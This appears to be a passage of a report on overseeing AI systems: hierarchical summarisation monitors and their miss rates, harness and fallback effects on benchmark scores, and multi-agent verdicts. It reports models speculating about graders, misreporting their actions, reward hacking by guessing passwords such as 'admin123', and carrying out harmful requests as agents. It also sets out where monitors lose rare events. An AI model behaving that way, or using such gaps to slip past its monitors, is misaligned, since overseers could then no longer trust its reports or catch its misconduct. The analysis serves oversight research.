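*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that summarizes in two steps. A model first condenses each request and Claude's response, up to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred. It then combines hundreds of these summaries, typically from one user, into a report on that user's activity. The report cites representative interactions and assigns a level of harm, which helps determine what people review. The prompt lists kinds of harm but also asks for obviously harmful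 activity outside the list. For example, the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list did not cover.

Staff compared lower-level summaries with the originals and judged that 96 per cent were accurate enough and 98 per cent complete enough to decide whether the activity was harmful. The completeness figure implies that about 2 per cent of summaries had major omissions, which is the closest thing to a published miss rate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote the summaries, so current models may do better.

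An overall figure like this can be high even when the summariser fails on rare events. Suppose 100 of 100,000 interactions are harmful and the summariser leaves the harmful part out of every one. If its other summaries are perfect, 99.9 per cent of all summaries are still complete. Anthropic's sample included the company's own red-teaming, in which staff deliberately misuse the system, so harmful cases were probably more common than in ordinary traffic. Even so, a separate completeness figure for harmful interactions would be more useful.

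Upper-level reports are harder to check because they contain broader inferences. When reviewers agreed that a report indicated a possible violation, they read the interactions it cited and a random sample of others. Sumers and colleagues found the reports highly reliable. They also measured precision and recall for the harm classifications, but did not publish the figures. The check they describe starts with reports that already looked suspicious, so it can reveal false alarms but not users whose reports wrongly looked harmless.

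According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August 2026, the company's automated offline monitoring has expanded to cover most other internal use of frontier agents.

### How much survives several levels

If each level of summary keeps a detail with probability 0.9, the detail survives three levels with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so more than a quarter of the details are lost. A typical book has four levels, which keep about 66 per cent. To keep 90 per cent through four levels, each level would have to keep about 97.4 per cent.

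The calculation assumes that the levels are independent, so a detail that has survived one level is no more likely than any other to survive the next. In practice, some details are more prominent than others. Suppose that half are major points and half are minor ones, and that each level keeps a major point with probability 0.99 and a minor one with probability 0.81. The first level still keeps 90 per cent of the details on average, and about 75 per cent survive all three levels, slightly more than under independence. These include 97 per cent of the major points but only 53 per cent of the minor ones.

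A summary of many transcripts mostly describes what is typical of them, so a summariser is likely to treat a rare event as minor even if it is serious. Wu and colleagues told labellers to penalise unnecessary small details and, at higher levels, to favour larger themes over individual events. Those instructions make sense for novels, but they would teach a transcript summariser to leave out a single odd episode.

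Common behaviour also has more chances to reach the top summary. If a behaviour occurs in three transcripts and each mention survives with probability 0.729, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.271³, or about 98 per cent. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because the three mentions pass through the same summaries near the top.

The revealing detail may also be a single remark. In one episode from Opus 4.8's early training, a user wanted a lesson in a learning app to go live on a date that had already passed. The model reasoned that the grader's clock might be set earlier, rather than asking about the date. The summary "the model set up the lesson pages and noticed a conflict over the date" would be accurate, but it would omit the speculation about the grader, the detail an overseer would want to know.

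Searching for a specific concern reduces this loss, because the summary can use its limited space for the relevant details. Wu and colleagues tried this by adding a question about the book to the prompt at every step. They judged that 29 of 100 questions could be answered correctly from the resulting summaries, compared with 10 of 100 from ordinary ones. The test was small and they graded it themselves, but the difference is large. The drawback is that each new question requires summarising the whole book again.

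With longer contexts, a model can search a transcript without summarising it. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave Opus 4.8 a description of grader awareness and each full transcript, and asked whether the transcript showed it. Most of the long agentic coding episodes showed grader awareness at the start of reinforcement learning. In environments related to alignment, the rate was around 5 per cent at the end of training. The new test counted any reasoning about a grader that the prompt hadn't mentioned, whereas the earlier review's 0.1 per cent covered only speculation that departed from the task's intent. The new figures therefore don't show that the earlier review missed most cases.

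A named search can miss cases too. Anthropic used another classifier to look for episodes in which a model's final report contradicted what it had done. Anthropic designed it to flag only clear-cut cases, so the true rate is probably higher than the 0.18 per cent it flagged among Mythos 5.1's episodes in one set of environments. Nobody can search for a concern they haven't thought of, but open-ended summaries can reveal a new kind of behaviour, which a named search can then count more reliably.

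### Whose judgement the top summary expresses

The top summary of a training review describes the parts of the monitored model's conduct that the summariser considers important. On the source test, the summaries of Opus 4.8's training count as Opus 4.7's writing, apart from any quotations. People influence what is selected through the prompt, and by choosing which summaries to follow up and what to publish. If Opus 4.7 describes an episode as harmless in a summary, that is its own judgement, even if Opus 4.8 took every action in the episode.

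A bias in the summariser can therefore affect what people read. For example, Opus 4.7's leniency towards transcripts labelled as Claude's reached 0.4 points on a 10-point scale in one version of Anthropic's test. If researchers read only transcripts above a certain level of concern, a shift of that size could push a borderline transcript below the cutoff, though it would not hide a flagrant one. A monitored model may also try to influence what an automated reader sees.

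The summariser can also add material from its own knowledge. GPT-3 summarised a prequel to the *Hunger Games* novels, and a labeller noticed that the summary mentioned characters who appear only in the original trilogy. In another test, Wu and colleagues renamed many characters in a *Harry Potter* book, including Voldemort, but GPT-3 still turned "you-know-who" into "Voldemort". A summariser that has learned a lot about reward hacking could likewise attribute a familiar motive to a model when the transcript doesn't support it.

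The summary also depends on where the software cuts the text. Even with GPT-3 set to minimise randomness, dividing the same book at different points produced significantly different summaries. An overseer can therefore run an easy version of the swap test by changing the divisions and keeping the model and transcripts the same. If a concern appears in the top-level summary under several divisions, it is less likely to be an accident of where one part ended. Agreement would not rule out a bias in the summariser, which would affect every run.

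### Links, samples and planted cases

The simplest safeguard is to link each claim in a summary to its source. Wu and colleagues point out that someone with access to every level can trace an isolated fact back to the original text. Sumers and colleagues do this by having upper-level reports cite specific interactions. A reviewer who follows the links can catch invented events and many misreadings.

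Quotations are easier to check than paraphrases, but they can still mislead. Labellers noticed that GPT-3 occasionally chose a quotation that misrepresented a character, for example when the character was pretending to be someone else. A quotation from an agent's transcript needs enough surrounding text to show whether the agent was stating a plan, considering one or rejecting it. Links also don't reveal omissions, because a summary can't link to an event it leaves out.

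A reader who suspects an omission can check the summaries one level down. Wu and colleagues gave a question-answering model either the final summary of a book or the longer summaries just below it. Its answers matched the reference answers somewhat better with the longer summaries, scoring 21.0 rather than 18.5 out of 100 for word overlap. Keeping the intermediate summaries takes little storage and would help an auditor find the level at which a detail disappeared.

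To find omissions that nobody suspects, someone has to read originals that the summariser didn't flag. A random sample works well for common problems. If 10 per cent of transcripts contain a behaviour, reading 30 at random gives about a 96 per cent chance of seeing it. If only 0.1 per cent contain it, a 95 per cent chance requires reading about 3,000. Random reading is therefore more useful for checking the quality of summaries than for finding rare events.

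A case from Mythos 5.1's training illustrates the value of reading originals. Early in the run, manual reviewers found that some computer-use environments rewarded destructive actions. For example, some tasks opened at a login screen without supplying a password, which encouraged the model to guess common ones such as "admin123". Anthropic says model-based classifiers often can't tell what counts as reward hacking in such complex environments. After the manual review, it audited all the computer-use environments and found that around half either rewarded hacking or made it possible. Anthropic doesn't say whether the reviewers chose the originals at random.

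Reading randomly chosen customer data conflicts with privacy. Sumers and colleagues mention this, along with the volume of traffic, as a reason not to have people review traffic that classifiers haven't flagged. The privacy objection is weaker for training transcripts, which generally record artificial tasks rather than customers' work.

Overseers could also run a second summariser and read the originals wherever the two summaries disagree. As with a second reviewer, this helps only to the extent that the two summarisers make different mistakes, so one from another model family would be better. Neither Wu's group nor Sumers's tested one summariser as a check on another, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

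A tester could measure the miss rate directly by hiding transcripts with known misconduct among ordinary ones and counting how many of them reach a human reader, just as planted errors could measure it for Claude's reviews. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview lists a section on red-teaming the company's monitoring of reinforcement learning, so Anthropic has done some adversarial testing of this kind of oversight. For recursive summaries, the planted cases should vary in how often they occur and how openly the model describes what it is doing. A tool that finds a behaviour when 50 of 1,000 transcripts contain it may miss it when only one does.

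## Harnesses and fallback models, and which system a result describes

Summarisers and critics work on text that a model has already written. A harness acts earlier, through the model's memory and tools, so it affects both how well the model performs and what a reader sees.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The benchmark is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with human players.

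A game can run for hundreds of turns, so the model has to carry what it has learned from one request to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two ways of doing this. With the Standard harness, the model writes visible notes and chooses which ones to keep. With the Provider Adapter harness, the software preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and uses compaction to shorten long conversations. OpenAI built both of these Provider Adapter features for its own models.

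ARC Prize tested Astra with each harness at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels. Switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter adds 36 points at maximum effort and more than 80 at low effort. The effect of the effort setting also depends on the harness. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent with reasoning switched off, and extra effort added about 3 points at most. With the Standard harness, it scored half as much at low effort as it did with reasoning switched off. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but a model without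 private reasoning may do more of its reasoning in the visible notes, which the Standard harness keeps.

ARC Prize treats the Standard result as the "apples-to-apples" figure for comparing models from different companies, because every model gets the same minimal interface. It uses the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. It also says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI (artificial general intelligence), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

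OpenAI claims in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9 per cent. The results table also lists 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5. In a footnote, OpenAI says it ran Astra with its own harness, which changes two settings "to better match real-world performance", but doesn't mention there that Sol's score came from a harness without those changes. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had repeated the comparison between 99.9 and 7.8 without this caveat. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7 against 7.8, which is still a very large improvement.

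The announcement also quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, as saying that Astra beat the human baseline for action efficiency on 96 per cent of levels. That result comes from the Provider Adapter harness, but neither the quotation nor the text around it mentions this.

ARC Prize does not appear to have corrected either score since. Its testing policy now lists the two harnesses as separate conditions and commits it to labelling every result with the harness used. TNW reported slightly different figures from two other sources. ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet gave the Standard score as 66 per cent in a post, and the draft announcement that OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6 per cent instead of 99.9. The draft figure matches the Provider Adapter run at maximum effort, so OpenAI probably switched to the best of the six runs, which would fit its stated practice of reporting the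 maximum score at any effort. ARC Prize uses a single run for each result, so the differences among the six Provider Adapter scores may be due to chance.

### The argument over the harness

The dispute began before Astra's release. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, Sol scored 38.3 per cent on the public games, up from 13.3 per cent, and wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on those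 games.

OpenAI argues that it trains and deploys its models with these settings, so a test without them measures a product that nobody uses. The Decoder reports ARC Prize's reply that official scores use a standardised approach without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize originally adopted this rule to measure the intelligence of the model, not that of the people who built a system around it. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder.

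The Duke result is a good reason to exclude harnesses that contain a strategy for particular games, but a weaker reason to exclude retained reasoning and compaction, which contain no strategy and are available to any developer who uses OpenAI's interface. The better argument for the Standard harness is that companies' memory features differ, so a gap between two models might come from better compaction software instead of better weights. But the Standard harness can still affect models unequally, because a model trained with its reasoning kept available loses more when the harness discards that reasoning than a model that learned to rely on notes.

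Other results suggest that the ranking of models depends on the choice of harness. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives that model a score of 30.16 per cent, less than half of Astra's score with the Standard harness. But TNW reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness from Nvidia. The score also depends on the number of actions, so Opus 5 may still have scored below 100 per cent, and Nvidia's harness may provide more help than OpenAI's. Even so, much of Astra's lead could disappear if each model used the best harness anyone has tried.

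These scores allow a partial swap test. With the Standard harness, replacing Sol with Astra adds 55 points. With Astra at maximum effort, replacing the Standard harness with the Provider Adapter adds 36. On these figures the model matters more, though at low effort the harness clearly matters more. A full comparison would also need Sol's score with the Provider Adapter on the same games. OpenAI's 38.3 per cent can't be used for this because it comes from the public games, and ARC Prize used a separate, mostly confidential set for the other figures.

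The harnesses differ in how much an overseer can read, as well as in their scores. In the Standard harness, Astra wrote notes in a compact shorthand it invented, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". A person can learn to read these notes, which contain the information the model selected to carry forward. The system with the Provider Adapter scored higher, but outsiders can check it less well because much of what the model carries forward is reasoning that ARC Prize can't see.

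### One model in three scaffolds

ARC Prize compared two harnesses for one model. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared three scaffolds across five models, and registered the hypotheses and design in advance. GAIA is a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that involve searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace gave each combination of model and scaffold three attempts at each of 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), and completed 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs.

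The first scaffold was ReAct, a standard loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In the second, Planner-Actor-Rater, the model plays three roles, breaking the task into parts, carrying them out with tools, and reviewing its own progress. In the third, the model writes a complete plan without using tools, then receives that plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out. Each run used the same weights for every role, and reasoning mode was off throughout.

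Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56 per cent of the Level 2 questions correctly with the ReAct scaffold and 84 per cent with Planner-Actor-Rater. This 28-point spread excludes runs in which Anthropic's interface returned an error code that the testing software could not read. The fault mostly affected the two more structured scaffolds. When Starace counted the affected runs as wrong answers, the spread fell to 14 points. The 28-point spread is an estimate of what the scaffold adds when the software works, while the 14-point spread reflects how the system ran during the study.

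The scaffolds also differed in their tools. Starace left ReAct with its original set, which included a full web browser, whereas the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Most of the spread in Opus's scores lies between ReAct and the other two, so it could come from the tools as much as from the way the scaffold organises the work. Comparing the two structured scaffolds is fairer because they had identical tools. The clearest difference between them was in Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, which scored only 22.6 per cent on Level 1 when it had to plan everything first, well below its score with either of the other scaffolds.

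The table gives the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points, without the runs affected by the fault.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. Among the Claude models, this held for the easier questions but not the harder ones, where the most capable model had the largest gap between scaffolds. The effect of scaffolds differed significantly across the five models (p < 0.0001). On Level 2, Planner-Actor-Rater clearly beat ReAct for the three Claude models, but its advantage for Gemini and GPT-5.5 was small enough to be due to chance. An evaluator therefore can't measure a scaffold's effect on one model and subtract it from another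 model's score.

Starace's figures imply that changing the scaffold can reverse the ranking of two models. With ReAct, Gemini scored about 69 per cent on Level 2 and Opus scored 56. With Planner-Actor-Rater, Opus scored 84 and Gemini about 75. The reversal depends on excluding faulty runs, since Opus gains much less when they count as wrong. Starace also cites a broader study by Ndzomga, covering 33 scaffolds and eight benchmarks, in which the order of the models stayed stable but their absolute scores became hard to predict. Reversals may therefore be uncommon, but results from a single scaffold can't rule one out.

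Starace concludes that a score from one scaffold is an estimate of how the model performs in that scaffold, not a property of the model itself. He suggests running the benchmark with at least one other scaffold to see whether the headline score changes much. This would be expensive for ARC-AGI-3, where each of the twelve Astra runs cost between about $17,000 and $50,000.

### Whether dispositions carry over

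These results concern ability. Safety assessments also try to measure dispositions, such as whether a model would deceive its operator or resist being shut down. Many use questionnaires, which describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do. One question casts the model as a babysitter and asks it to choose between keeping the child safe and exposing the child to something lethal.

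Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that safety questionnaires depend on scaffold-generalization, their term for the assumption that a model's answers about described situations generalise to its behaviour in real ones when it runs inside a scaffold. They give four ways this assumption can fail.

A model may receive different inputs in a questionnaire than it would as an agent. In one example, the model reads in a questionnaire that its weights will be retired tomorrow in favour of a version with more safety training, and that it could secretly copy itself. It is then asked whether it would. An agent in that position would receive messages about lunch, a fire-safety policy and an email announcing the new version. Nobody would point out the opportunity or ask the question. Models also change their answers when the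 wording changes in trivial ways. If two descriptions of the same situation get opposite answers, at least one of those answers is wrong about what the model would do.

The outputs differ too. A questionnaire usually offers a few options, often phrased to make the moral issue obvious, while an agent takes a long series of small actions, such as opening a file and copying it to another folder, each of which may look harmless by itself.

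An agent's behaviour can change over continual interaction. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation and succeeded against GPT-4 in 56 per cent of attempts. They also cite evidence that models make more mistakes once their own earlier mistakes are in the context. A single answer to a single question can't show either effect.

The last difference is in internal processing. Scaffolds prompt a model to plan and reason, and give it memory. In one cited study, a simple scaffold raised a model's success rate on a number puzzle from about 7 per cent to as much as 74 per cent.

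That last result, like several others in the paper, shows that scaffolds change what a model can do, but not that they change what it is inclined to do. The most direct evidence on inclination comes from studies that compare the same models in chat and as agents. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models which usually refused harmful requests in a chat often carried out the same requests when acting as agents, even without a jailbreak. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that, after standard safety training, a misaligned model behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence preliminary and say that whether scaffold-generalization holds is still an open empirical question.

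There is a serious case for the opposite view, because the same weights produce every action in both settings and a scaffold mostly affects them by changing the text they receive. If training has given a model a stable character, as research on persona vectors suggests it can, that character should show in an agent's decisions as well as in its answers. Starace describes an experiment by Gringras (2026) that supports this. Across six leading models, four deployment configurations and 62,808 observations, scaffolds had only small effects on measured safety once the evaluation format was held constant.

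That condition may explain much of the disagreement. Gringras changed the scaffold but kept the format fixed, whereas comparing a chat with an agent changes both. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question about deleting a colleague's files. Gringras's result suggests that adding a planning step before the answer may make little difference. Replacing the question with a real folder and a command line is a much larger change, and the studies by Andriushchenko and MacDiarmid suggest that it matters. A questionnaire result may therefore hold across scaffolds and still not predict what the model does when it can act.

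It also depends on which conclusion an overseer wants to carry over. A questionnaire might correctly show that one model is safer than another and still be badly wrong about how often either misbehaves. The ranking may be enough for choosing between two models, but it isn't enough for deciding whether a model can run unattended, because an agent that takes a million actions can do a lot of damage even if it misbehaves too rarely for a questionnaire to detect.

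Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young propose validating safety tests with model organisms, which are models that researchers have trained to have a known bad disposition. If a questionnaire can't identify a model that reliably sabotages code when it runs as an agent, its results for other models mean little. A tester could also present the same decision to a model as a question and as a situation during a task, and count how often the answer matches the action. The tester should compare them case by case, because the overall rates can match even when the answers don't predict any of the failures. For example, a model might answer that it would behave well in 95 of 100 cases and do so in 95, but all five failures could be in cases where it gave that answer.

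### When a different model answers

A harness changes the conditions in which a model works. With a fallback model or a router, a different model can answer some requests under the same product name.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, the name covered a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them. The choice depended on how complex the request was, whether it needed tools and whether the user had asked for careful thought. Smaller versions took over when a user reached a usage limit. Two people who asked "GPT-5" the same question could therefore get answers from different models. Versions still vary between products, and OpenAI notes in the Astra announcement that the GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary ChatGPT conversations differs slightly from the one it offers in Codex and to developers.

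A safeguard fallback switches models based on a request's topic rather than its difficulty. Claude Fable 5 and its successors have stronger safeguards than their Mythos counterparts and refuse many requests about biology and hacking. When OpenAI tested Fable 5.1 on HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of medical questions, it had Claude Opus 5 answer any that Fable refused.

OpenAI reports 58.1 per cent for Fable 5.1 on this benchmark, 60.9 for Fable 5 and 56.4 for Opus 5. The first figure is a mixture. If f is the share of questions that go to the fallback model, a is the main model's average on the questions it answers and b is the fallback model's average on the rest, then

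system score = (1 − f) × a + f × b

OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the share of questions that Fable 5.1 refused and Opus 5 answered instead, so readers can't work out Fable 5.1's score on the questions it answered itself. They also can't use Opus 5's overall score as its score on the refused questions, because those may be harder or easier than average. The announcement mentions a fallback only for Fable 5.1, so part of the apparent drop from Fable 5 could come from Opus 5's answers.

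Suppose a model refuses 10 of 100 questions and averages 60 per cent on the other 90, while the fallback model averages 50 per cent on the 10. The combined system scores 59 per cent. If the evaluator counts refusals as wrong, the score is 54 per cent, and if the evaluator leaves them out, it is 60. All three scores are valid. The first measures what users get with the fallback, the second what they would get without it, and the third how good the model is when it answers. But if the model refused 60 questions, more than half of the combined score would depend on the fallback model.

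In its announcement, OpenAI handles Fable in three different ways within the same set of tables. It used a fallback model for the medical benchmark. It left the Fable models out of three scientific benchmarks because they refused most of the questions. For ExploitGym, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, it put Mythos's results in the Fable columns and said so in a footnote. Mythos may well be the right choice for measuring what the underlying model can do. But a customer who reads the column heading and expects Fable 5.1 to solve 30.4 per cent of such tasks will probably see a lower rate, because the safeguards exist largely to prevent that kind of work.

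In oversight, which answers the fallback replaces can matter much more than how it affects the average. Suppose an interviewer wants to learn a model's views on sabotage and asks it 1,000 questions, 50 of them on that subject. If a safeguard diverts 40 of those 50 to another model, the fallback writes 4 per cent of all the answers but 80 per cent of the answers about sabotage. The interviewer would learn very little about the named model's views on sabotage, despite learning a great deal about its views on other subjects.

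Diverting a question to a fallback model can also affect later answers. If the scaffold then returns the conversation to the first model, the fallback model's answer appears in the context as if it were the first model's own earlier turn. The first model may defend that answer or continue its reasoning. Labeling each response with the model that produced it would show readers where this happened, and an evaluator could rerun the later questions with the fallback model's answer removed.

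### Testing the model or the deployed system

OpenAI's announcement includes a case that covers all four combinations of model and safeguard. The company tested how often agents cause unintended harm on computer tasks it chose to provoke misbehaviour. Auto-review, a safeguard in Codex, checks an agent's actions and can block them.

| Model | Without auto-review | With auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
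| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

Sol's rate is about nine times Astra's without auto-review and about 2.4 times Astra's with it. Starting from Sol alone, adding auto-review lowers the rate by 17.7 points and replacing the model with Astra lowers it by 19.6, so the two changes help about equally. The models rank in the same order in both columns, which somewhat supports the view that dispositions carry over, but the size of the difference clearly depends on more than the weights. These are a developer's own figures on an internal test, and the announcement doesn't say which model's failures guided the selection of tasks. If OpenAI chose tasks that made Sol misbehave, the comparison would make Sol look worse.

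The first column helps show what the model is inclined to do when nothing stops it. Developers need to know this because safeguards can fail and because they don't control every scaffold. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out, customers who reach a model through an API can put it into any number of scaffolds, most of which its developer has never seen. A filter that blocks harmful actions in one product may be missing from another. The second column is closer to what happens to someone who uses Codex with its default protections, which is what a customer or an insurer would mostly want to know.

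Tests without safeguards can mislead in the other direction. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, another test of writing attacks on software, but OpenAI turned off its production safeguards for the test. The public version refuses to create even a demonstration attack. The score is strong evidence about how dangerous the model would be if someone stole the weights or got round the safeguards, but it is little evidence of what an ordinary customer can do.

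Every test of a model uses some scaffold, since something has to supply the prompt and handle the output. Even a minimal harness involves choices about memory and tools, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show how much capability it can hide. An overseer's choice of harness should depend on which kind of error would do more harm. An evaluator who wants to show that a model can't do something dangerous should use the strongest harness available, because a weak one could produce false reassurance. To show that a model behaves well, the evaluator needs several different harnesses, including some without safeguards. An evaluator comparing two models can use the same harness for both or the best available for each, and ideally reports both results. For claims about a product, the evaluator should test the deployed configuration.

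That configuration may not last. When OpenAI released Astra, it was testing a new way for Codex to handle long tasks, in which the model keeps notes and can search earlier parts of its work instead of relying on repeated compaction. OpenAI planned to make this the default within weeks. A launch-day safety test of "Astra in Codex" would then describe a system most users no longer had, even though the model's name and weights were the same. Starace's results suggest that a change in the scaffold could move the result in either direction.

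### What a report has to state

For others to attribute a result to the right system, a report should state:

- the exact model version, including whether it is a public, internal or reduced-safeguard version;
- the harness and its version, with the system prompt, the tools, and what the model can carry from one step to the next;
- the reasoning effort, the limits on time and tokens, and how the evaluator chose among settings if it tried several;
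- which safeguards were on, and how the evaluator scored refusals;
- which model produced each answer, and the share that came from a fallback or router, broken down by topic;
- the number of runs, the number that failed for technical reasons, and how the score treats them;
- whether the other models in a comparison ran under the same conditions;
- any later change to a published figure, with the reason for it.

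The report should also name any other models that wrote prompts, carried out subtasks or graded the results. This becomes much harder with large teams of agents.

Most of this fits in one sentence, such as "GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games, in one run at maximum effort with the Standard harness." Readers can tell from this which other scores are comparable. They need a footnote, ARC Prize's table and some knowledge of OpenAI's API to work out the same for the announcement's "99.9% score". Where a safety report covers hundreds of results, the developer could publish each configuration as a file that outsiders can rerun, as ARC Prize does with its testing code.

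## Teams of agents, their joint conclusions and their faults

A full description of a system's configuration lists its parts, but it may not show which part produced a given result. Tracing a result to its source is especially hard when several agents work on one task, each a model instance with its own instructions and tools. Such a team can publish a conclusion that most of its members reject, and it can fail in ways that nobody can trace to one member.

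### A verdict that most of the team rejects

Suppose three agents review a new AI system, which is safe only if claims P and Q are both true. P is that the monitor works, and Q is that the system's capability is below a danger threshold.

| | P | Q | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Safe |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | Not safe |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | Not safe |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Not safe |

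Each agent's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. The scaffold publishes "safe" if it takes a vote on each claim and combines the results, but "not safe" if it takes a vote on the agents' verdicts. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002 they proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No rule can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements if it accepts every consistent combination of individual judgements, treats all members alike and settles each proposition in the same way, using only the votes on that proposition.

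The published verdict therefore depends on the voting rule, which may be a single line of code that no reader sees. In the swap test, changing the rule reverses the verdict even though the agents and their votes stay the same. If a coordinating model writes up the reviews instead, it may follow either rule without stating which.

When safety requires every claim to be true, a majority vote on each claim is never stricter than a majority vote on the verdict, because if most agents accept all the claims, then most agents accept each one. The two rules can therefore disagree only when the claim votes yield "safe" and the verdict vote yields "not safe".

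Larger teams can make the conflict more common. Suppose each agent independently has a 60 per cent chance of accepting each claim (an invented figure). The two rules then disagree in about 12 per cent of cases with three agents and about 96 per cent with 101. In the larger team, a majority almost always accepts each claim, but only about 36 per cent of agents accept both.

There is a good argument for voting on the claims. If P and Q are both true and each agent is right about each claim 60 per cent of the time, 101 agents will almost always reach the correct verdict by voting on the claims, but almost never by voting on the verdict itself. This assumes that the agents' mistakes are independent, though, and instances of one model are likely to share many of them. A wrong "safe" may also do far more harm than a wrong "not safe", which favours voting on the verdict, the stricter rule.

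Whichever rule a developer chooses, "the agents found the system safe" would be a false report of the case in the table, because two of the three agents would fail the endorsement test for that sentence. List and Pettit take such cases as a reason to attribute judgements to the group itself, and an overseer could accept that and say that the group's verdict was "safe". The overseer would still need the individual votes, because agents 2 and 3 object to different things and staff can investigate both objections.

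### Finding the step that made a team fail

When a team gets something wrong, its developers want to know which agent to fix. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether a language model can work this out from the log. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems that tried to answer real-world questions. An algorithm assembled all but one of the systems, and people designed the other, which has five specialised agents, including one that operates a web browser.

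The researchers define a decisive error by asking what would have happened otherwise. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake by agent i at step t is decisive if

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

Everything before step t stays the same, and the later actions change "accordingly to ensure correctness". If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the cause.

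This definition has a problem with runs that contain more than one mistake. Suppose one agent misreads a date and another later makes an unrelated arithmetic mistake, either of which would spoil the answer. If "ensure correctness" covers only the consequences of the misread date, correcting the date still leaves the arithmetic wrong, so neither mistake is decisive. If it covers every later mistake, correcting even a harmless early slip leads to success, so the slip counts as decisive. Choosing the earliest error is also a convention. When one agent introduces a mistake and a checking agent misses it, the rule assigns the fault to the first agent, although the developers may gain more from improving the checker.

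Three experts applied the definition by reading the logs, which took each of them 23 to 31 hours. They marked 15 to 30 per cent of their annotations as uncertain and discussed these until they agreed. The labels are therefore careful judgements about what would have happened, and a model whose answer differs from a label isn't always wrong.

Zhang and colleagues then tested three ways of having GPT-4o, a 2024 model, find the responsible agent and the step where the mistake occurred. The model either read the whole log at once, went through it one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. The table averages the results over both types of system, with and without the correct answer to the original question.

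| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The highest accuracies, 53.5 per cent for the agent and 14.2 per cent for the step, come from different methods. Reading the whole log helped the model compare the agents, but it then chose the correct step less often than random guessing would. Using the whole log to choose the agent and then checking only that agent's steps raised step accuracy on the hand-designed system to 12.3 per cent, from 7.9 per cent for the best single method. This combination also used almost nine times as many tokens as reading the log once.

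Accuracy fell as logs grew longer, and in logs of 93 to 130 steps all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps. Counting answers within five steps of the decisive one raised the best score on the hand-designed system to 43.1 per cent, and answers that close could still save a developer some reading. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek R1 did not consistently beat GPT-4o. Current models may do much better.

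The methods were more useful for finding patterns. On the hand-designed system, all three correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often across all the failures. A developer could reasonably use that result to decide which agent to improve first, but not to blame that agent for a particular failure.

### Changing the input to find the fragile component

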